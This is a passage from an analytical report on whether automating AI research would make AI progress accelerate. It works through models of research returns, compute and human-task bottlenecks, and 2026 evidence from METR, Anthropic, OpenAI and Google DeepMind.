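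They held the number of chips constant and started from the moment when AI systems replace every human researcher at an AI company. Thirty AI systems replace each researcher. They are equally capable and think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

Because labour makes up only half of research effort in their model, its exponent is 0.5λ, and their central values give a sum of 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05. This is barely above the threshold, and each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. These are the main inputs:

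| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Exponent on AI labour (0.5λ in the central case) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because of duplicated work and the fixed supply of experimental compute. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a factor of 15, the product of 2.8 from having more researchers and 5.5 from their greater speed. In a survey of five AI researchers, the average answer implied a factor of 10 when they estimated the total effect directly and 28 when they estimated its sources separately. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains.

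The results compare software progress after the takeover with recent AI progress from software and hardware together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has contributed half, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, the last column uses their range for the initial speed-up to show the chances if that speed-up lasted, with no later acceleration, slowdown or limit.

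| Progress | Chance in the simulations | Chance at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns. They mostly reflect the guess about the initial speed-up, and whether φ is high enough for acceleration makes little difference on average. It matters much more for the chance of a short, intense burst. The chance of three years of progress in four months roughly doubles.

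Davidson and Houlden say that progress will probably accelerate at first, with a simulated probability of about 60%. This figure follows from the range they chose for r, because about 60% of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. It therefore adds no evidence to the estimate of r. They describe the model as a rough calculation and advise readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

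### How far can software improve?

No software can make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist, so r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought estimates how far away that point is by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10^24 operations as the person grows up and learns. If training the first AI systems able to take over AI research requires 10^28 operations, they learn one ten-thousandth as efficiently as a person. Allowing for uncertainty, this leaves room for two to six tenfold gains in efficiency before AI training matches human learning.

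Human learning is probably far from the limit too. People spend much of their time on things other than their work, and brains have physical constraints that computers don't. The largest possible gain comes from more data. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in thirty years, counting one per second. By the rules for language models, that is far too little data for its size, and correcting this could save a factor of 10 to 100,000. Multiplying all these factors gives 4 to 14 further tenfold gains. Davidson and Houlden cut the top of the range to 10 because some of the factors may overlap, and arrive at a total of 6 to 16.

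This range is very speculative. Counting one piece of data per second is arbitrary, and nobody knows whether the rules for language models apply to brains. Even the low end would be far beyond past experience, since the 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 amounts to less than three tenfold gains. But Eth and Davidson argue there is no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, because humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

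In the simulations, r again falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. From the central inputs, we can calculate what this means for φ along the way:

| Share of the distance covered (log scale) | r | φ | Each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.97 times as long |
| One sixth | 1.0 | 0.70 | the same |
| One half | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.15 times as long |
| Three quarters | 0.3 | 0 | 1.62 times as long |
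| Nine tenths | 0.12 | −1.5 | 4.6 times as long |

Progress stops accelerating after one sixth of the distance, but fishing out begins only after three quarters. For most of the slowdown, past discoveries still make later ones easier. A company that waited for φ to turn negative would therefore notice the slowdown very late.

The straight-line fall in r is only a convenient assumption. Returns could collapse long before the limit, perhaps because further gains need huge experiments, or they could stay high until software is almost perfect. Ord adds that progress might stop well short of any ultimate limit. It could reach the best that neural networks can do, for instance, or run out of training data on subjects people rarely write about.

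Ord also argues that the usual equation exaggerates how explosive the acceleration would be. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, and each round takes some time, which he calls the "generation time". In the extreme case where λ and φ are both 1, A grows at a rate of A² per unit of time. If A starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one full unit, A instead goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That is still faster than exponential growth, but A would reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough.

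Training a new model currently takes months, so this is a real constraint, though developers can shorten it. In one variant of their simulations, Davidson and Houlden assume that whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, developers use part of their gains to halve training time. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changes. Ord objects that training time can't keep halving forever. He thinks a likely path is a period of rising growth rates, followed by steady exponential growth at machine speed and then a plateau. We can still use the condition λ + φ > 1 to predict whether growth rates rise at first, but not how high they go.

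### Help from chips and the rest of the economy

The threshold for φ assumes that only software improves. But AI can also help design better chips, which would let a company run more AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that a similar loop already exists, since better chips power better tools for designing chips.

Suppose that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that chip research has its own r. Both kinds of progress multiply the AI workforce, so we can add the two values, and progress accelerates if

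r for software + r for chips > 1

For example, software research with a λ of 0.5 and a φ of −0.5 has an r of 0.33, so on its own its progress would slow down. If r for chips is 0.8, the two values sum to 1.13 and both technologies accelerate, despite fishing out in software research.

The real value of r for chips may be much higher. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start from an r of about 5 for all inputs to chip research. They reduce it to 3 because human thinking accounts for only about 60% of those inputs, double it because more computing power also allows smarter models, then lower it to about 4 to allow for falling returns. They expect r to stay above 1 even as today's chip technology approaches its physical limits. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone and 75% for software and chip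 design together. These are rough judgments, and an r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast start. Ord notes that some hardware improvements, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips, can take decades.

The third loop in their note is physical production, where fishing out matters least. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can produce twice as much without any new ideas. That puts the loop at the threshold, so even a small contribution from research pushes it past. The economy-wide r of about 0.3 would be enough, although it implies a φ of about −2. Scarce natural resources could weaken this loop, but they argue that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. They give a 90% chance of acceleration when all three loops operate.

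World population shows how such a loop can work. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and some of them found better ways to farm, which fed still more people.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a general model. Discoveries in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Explosive growth is therefore still possible when φ is below the software-only threshold, because feedback from other sectors can make up the shortfall.

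In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Ord's point about generation times applies here too, so the date is better read as the time by which some limit outside the model would have to constrain growth. The small amount of automation needed in other sectors is the more important result. It suggests that even a precise estimate of φ for software alone couldn't settle whether AI progress will accelerate.

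## Can limited compute or human-only tasks cancel strong spillovers?

Yes, either can. If AI labour can't replace experimental compute, progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows for any φ below 1, however many AI researchers those chips can run. Progress also slows if some research tasks still need people and AI takes over those tasks too slowly.

### When extra researchers stop helping

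Adding AI researchers may not speed up progress proportionally if they share a fixed amount of experimental compute, just as ten bakers who share one oven can't bake ten times as much bread as one baker. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to self-sustaining acceleration.

How serious the problem is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the most research for its money will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if σ is below 1.

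Suppose that labour and experimental compute start out equally important, and that AI then multiplies the labour while compute stays the same. Research effort rises by these factors:

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Infinity | 2 | no limit | no limit |

In the first column, the first tenfold increase in labour produces most of the possible gain. After that, almost every AI researcher is waiting to run a test.

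Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what this means for acceleration in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to A. The last column applies their conditions to a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.6, which produced acceleration when AI labour was the only input:

| Labour and compute are | Progress accelerates if | With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.6 |
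|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so it speeds up |
| In between (σ = 1, equal weights) | φ + λ/2 > 1 | 0.85, so it slows down |
| Complements (σ below 1) | φ > 1 | 0.6, so it slows down |

Davidson and Houlden's central simulations used the middle case. In the last case, research effort has a ceiling, so λ drops out and progress could keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused explosive progress.

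These conditions describe the long run, and the ceiling on research effort can be high. With equal weights, research effort can at most double if σ is 0.5, but it can rise about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. A σ just below 1 would therefore allow a great deal of progress before compute became a serious limit.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Their estimate of σ is the slope of the relationship between research compute per employee and the ratio of wages to compute prices, with both on logarithmic scales.

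The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, and a software-only acceleration would be possible.

Their second calculation gave the opposite answer. It counted experiments as large as the company's biggest training runs, rather than raw compute. These runs grew so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if researchers were of little use without such experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case where extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

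The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The data aren't enough to tell whether they do. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so changes in headcount determine most of the result.

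The first estimate has problems too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. Even so, if the inputs had equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 300 times its starting level, so in practice it is much closer to their first answer than to their second.

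### Ways around the compute limit

Better software could reduce the compute each experiment needs, as it does for contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun. Suppose each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again φ + λ > 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that better algorithms don't remove the compute bottleneck if developers spend the efficiency gains on larger models and useful experiments must match those models in size. Each experiment then needs as much compute as before. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its best model at the same level of capability and using the savings for research.

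Researchers can also learn from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-size one, a company can do a thousand times as many with the same total compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-off gain, and the condition for acceleration changes only if researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs to large ones. Researchers can already predict some results from very small runs, and AI researchers might find ways to make such predictions more reliable.

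Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers it a crux whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. A single small test can understate an advantage that grows with scale, as the transformer's does. But Gundlach and colleagues detected that growth by comparing small models of several sizes, so researchers don't always need a huge run to discover that an idea's benefit depends on scale.

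Another option is to choose experiments more carefully, since wasteful experiments accounted for most of the agents' costs in METR's speedrun tests. If one experiment in five is worth running, perfect selection would yield at most five times as many useful experiments from the same compute. Better researchers might also design more informative experiments, or find improvements by reasoning alone.

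These replies make it unlikely that research is already close to a hard limit. But an acceleration would last only if the savings kept growing as A rises, and there is little evidence on whether they would.

### Weak links in research

A company could have plenty of compute and still depend on work that only people can do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks "weak links", because slow progress on them holds back everything else.

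In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) estimates how much these tasks matter. He treats research as complementary tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make discoveries if AI became infinitely good at some of them. His main example uses a σ of 0.5 between tasks, the typical value in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study looked at how people's contributions combine, so the value could be different when machines do some of the tasks.

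If machines account for a third of research spending at the start, the rate of discovery rises by these factors:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Rate of discovery multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| All of the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| Those, plus a quarter of the tasks people do | 4 |
| Those, plus 90% of the tasks people do | 225 |

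Automating more tasks therefore matters much more than making AI excel at a few. In this example, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI can do about half of the work people do now. Benjamin Jones expects larger gains in fields that are mostly thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in drug development or particle physics. Research on AI algorithms is hard to place between these groups because much of it is programming, but most ideas need testing on expensive hardware.

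Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. With a σ of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If cognitive work worth a third of the economy became infinitely productive, output would rise by 50%, a factor of 1.5. Benjamin Jones gets a factor of 2.25 for a third of research spending because he assumes the laboratory can move the money it saves to the tasks that are still slow.

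Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth keeps rising but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary and depend on estimates of past automation that Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT.

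An earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's model set φ to −2, reflecting the strong fishing out that Bloom and colleagues found in the American economy. Growth still accelerated, because each new idea made machines much more productive and helped them take over more tasks. Removing weak links can therefore speed up progress even when φ is negative, although the links that remain can hold it back even when φ is positive.

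### Does AI take over tasks fast enough?

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli applies this approach to AI research and derives two conditions for acceleration. He defines "capability" as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" as the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing a task better counts as higher efficiency in his model, because he assumes an excellent result is worth several adequate ones.

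The next table shows how the two interact when σ between tasks is 0.61, his central value. We use his formula to calculate research output relative to what the human staff could produce alone. The columns show the AI systems' labour in multiples of the human staff.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
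| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI can do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises output less than sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. But when AI labour is limited to ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't increase output, because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks.

To turn this into conditions for acceleration, suppose that a 1% rise in A increases efficiency by η (eta) percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. With human staff and compute fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if

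λη + φ > 1 and λμ/(1 − σ) + φ > 1

The first condition is the familiar one for the growth of AI labour. The second requires AI to take over human tasks quickly enough. If λ is again 0.5 and φ is 0.6, and η is 1, the first sum is 1.1, so efficiency improves fast enough. But if μ is 0.2, each doubling of A removes only 13% of the remaining human-only tasks, the second sum is 0.86, and progress eventually slows. Each doubling would have to remove more than about 19% of those tasks to prevent this slowdown. A higher φ makes both conditions easier to meet but guarantees neither unless it exceeds 1.

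Tadepalli estimates both returns in the same way as r, by dividing the growth of each kind of progress by the growth in research staff. Staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. In his central estimate, efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52).

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its METR time horizon and none longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. These figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

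The assumption about task length is weak. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software tasks, and a short decision, such as which project to drop, can be harder for AI than a long programming job. If many of the remaining human tasks are like that, capability returns are lower than 3.45. The median in Tadepalli's simulations is already only 2.01, because his central values for σ and for the distribution of task lengths are towards the favourable end of the ranges he considers.

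He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from those ranges:

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The evidence is too noisy to support a precise probability.

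He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while all the other inputs together account for 24%. His central estimate of that rate pools four sources that disagree widely. Efficiency returns would be about 1.36 if he used only the price of running models, and about 0.1 if he used only the innovations that help equally at any scale.

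The model's most important omission is experimental compute. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether those researchers would have enough chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments are complements, progress could slow down even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

Two other omissions from the model could make acceleration look less likely than it is. AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as more efficient at that task. AI also never takes over the last human tasks in the model, and if AI did, the capability condition would no longer matter.

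### When a bottleneck looks like fishing out

Benjamin Jones's equation represents φ and the strength of bottlenecks separately. Bottlenecks determine how much a surge in AI ability initially raises the rate of discovery, and φ determines how that rate changes as discoveries accumulate.

In data on past research, a shortage of compute is easy to confuse with past progress making research harder, because either can make discoveries per researcher fall. Suppose that φ is 0.6, λ is 0.5, and labour and experimental compute are complements with a σ of 0.5. AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed and A, the stock of ideas, rises tenfold. Research effort only doubles because compute is fixed. The doubled effort raises the rate of discovery by a factor of 1.4 and the larger stock of ideas raises it by a factor of 4, for a total increase of about 5.6-fold. Discoveries per unit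 of labour therefore fall, even though past progress has made research easier.

The larger stock of ideas was helping researchers a great deal, but they didn't have enough compute to test their new ideas. An economist who measured effort by labour alone would expect a tenfold rise from the extra researchers. Seeing a smaller rise, they would wrongly conclude that past discoveries had made new ones harder to find, and would estimate a φ of about −0.25.

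Human-only tasks can produce the same illusion. If a few people still choose all the projects, but an economist counts millions of AI programmers as research effort, the field will seem to be running out of ideas.

This mistake was less likely in the past, because AI companies' compute grew along with their staff. It becomes more likely if AI labour suddenly grows much faster than compute. An estimate of φ from the earlier period could then be correct and still give a poor forecast, because it contains no information about a limit that companies hadn't yet reached.

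A company could tell the two explanations apart by changing one input at a time. In the example, doubling experimental compute would raise the rate of discovery by about 41%, while doubling the number of AI researchers would raise it by less than 1%. If the economist were right that only labour mattered and ideas were running out, the results would be reversed. The difference also matters for future progress, because new chips or the automation of a human-only task can remove a bottleneck, but neither can replenish the easy ideas once researchers have found them.

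## Is AI help already outrunning the rising difficulty of research?

AI help probably isn't outrunning the rising difficulty of research yet, according to the most direct test so far. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that improvements in AI had raised research productivity a little over half as fast as a self-sustaining acceleration would require. More recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up at one AI company, Anthropic. But research effort has also been growing quickly, so progress could have sped up whether φ is positive or negative.

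### The 15% threshold

The test multiplies three quantities: the returns to research (r), how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up with human staff and compute held fixed. This is the earlier condition θr > 1, with θ written as the product of the last two quantities.

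Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute had each roughly tripled every year. They set the response of capability at 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise with training compute, so doubling A adds about 4.5 points to a model's score.

With an r of 1, research effort has to double for each doubling of A just to keep progress steady. So research effort must double over those 4.5 points, which is about 15% per point on a logarithmic scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it made its research 15% more productive.

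### The 9% estimate

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers at all. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a gain of about 12-fold.

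Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. METR (2026) had also found an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

Research as a whole also speeds up less than researchers do, because it depends on compute too. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that research overall would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. By the same relationship, making researchers four times as productive would make research about 2.1 times as fast, a gain of 5% per point.

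Kwa's note discusses another figure, an 8-fold rise in the code each Anthropic engineer adds per day. Suppose half of a researcher's time originally went into other work, and useful code always required a matching amount of that work. Faster coding could then at most double the output of useful code. An 8-fold rise means either that the extra code is useful without much more of the other work, or that a lot of it is worth little. Kwa mentions that AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that some of the added code is low-stakes work nobody would have bothered to do before.

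However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may have been much larger than the first ones. If researchers were 1.2 times as productive after the first 8 points and 4 times as productive after all 16, the gain was about 2% per point over the first 8 and 15% per point over the last 8, and 15% is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

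The threshold itself is uncertain because it depends on r. If research effort triples every year, the estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list imply very different thresholds:

| Growth in A per year | r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
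| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (Ho's guess, including post-training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's figure, a return of 9% would already be enough, but 5% would not. The conclusion that AI help falls short therefore depends as much on the choice of growth rate as on the staff survey.

### A check based on spending

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response of research effort without asking staff how productive they feel. They multiply the share of research spending used to run AI systems by γ (gamma), which compares the value of a smarter model with that of more copies. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one extra point on the index is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies.

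If γ is 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI systems to reach the 15% threshold. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share, but it seems to be rising fast. The median researcher at OpenAI used just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 a day in October, which would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. These are list prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

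### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

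OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), gives a better idea of how much work agents do. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

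The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. However, its supply of compute had grown a lot over the same period, so agents may not explain the whole increase. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. Most of these figures measure research effort, not how much progress each unit of effort produced.

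Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. A month later, in an interview published by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the help kept an already fast pace from slowing, or if most of it came after the period the company measured.

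### A faster pace at Anthropic

Anthropic reports the sharpest change in how its researchers work. Between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Its estimates of the resulting speed-up have been more cautious than the staff survey. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2. METR saw the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

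METR had access to the private version during an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic, and its staff also interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

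Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

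If capability is improving twice as fast without faster growth in compute, algorithmic progress must be more than twice as fast as before. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, A used to grow 3-fold, and both affect capability in the same way, algorithms accounted for about 42% of the earlier growth in capability. To double that growth without help from compute, algorithms would have to improve 3.4 times as fast, so A would grow about 40-fold a year. If capability is instead improving 1.4 times as fast, the figure for all developers, A would grow about 8.5-fold a year.

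Growth of 40-fold a year is near the top of even the widest ranges in existing estimates, which is a reason to suspect that the index overstates the change. Growth that fast would also require a much larger increase in effort than Anthropic's own estimates suggest. Effort would have had to jump to 3.4 times its previous trend if λ is 1, and to more than 11 times if λ is 0.5.

Some of the acceleration may have causes other than AI help. METR thinks such factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities began around the time developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it limits models to five attempts without outside tools. Todd, in *Are the last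 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also considers whether Anthropic was just catching up with its rivals.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. This would be important evidence, but outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks and most of the other evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

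A doubled pace also doesn't show that Anthropic has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Past that threshold, progress would keep speeding up even if staff and compute stopped growing, but both are still growing at Anthropic.

### Longer tasks and earlier forecasts

METR's tests of publicly available models also show rapid improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every 3.6 months. The best models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR can check. Tadepalli's calculation used a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months), so the newer trend is about 20% faster, although they use different sets of tasks.

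Models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If research still needs this kind of work and people have to do it, longer time horizons on programming tasks will make research effort appear to grow faster than it does.

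The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave only even odds of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

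In an earlier update, the AI Futures Project explained how one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, used three very different figures to estimate that AI was then speeding up coding by a factor of 2. A METR study had found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR believed this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey gave a factor of 4, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour.

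The group then assumed that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so a speed-up of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling and 5 after two. This is a simple way to forecast when AI will take over coding, but it doesn't estimate how quickly research gets harder. The group also chose its starting point by judgment, from sources that differ by a factor of almost four. Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that at least some informed forecasters were too cautious.

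### What the speed-up implies about φ

None of these sources measures φ. The threshold test needs only r, so a company's result need not show whether past discoveries make later ones easier.

A change of pace can reveal more, provided we know how much research effort has grown. Suppose that A rises tenfold in a year and that its percentage growth rate doubles over the same year. The absolute rate of discovery, dA/dt, has then risen 20-fold. If λ is 1 and effort rose by less than that, past discoveries must have helped. If effort rose by more, they must have made research harder:

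| Increase in research effort | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| 5-fold | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20-fold | 0 | 0.65 |
| 100-fold | −0.70 | 0.30 |

To estimate roughly which row is realistic, suppose a company's staff grows 2.4-fold and its agents go from contributing almost nothing to contributing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. If an agent's workday is worth as much as a person's, total labour rises almost 10-fold. If experimental compute grows 3.3-fold and has two-thirds of the weight, research effort rises a little less than 5-fold. That would make φ clearly positive, even if λ is 1.

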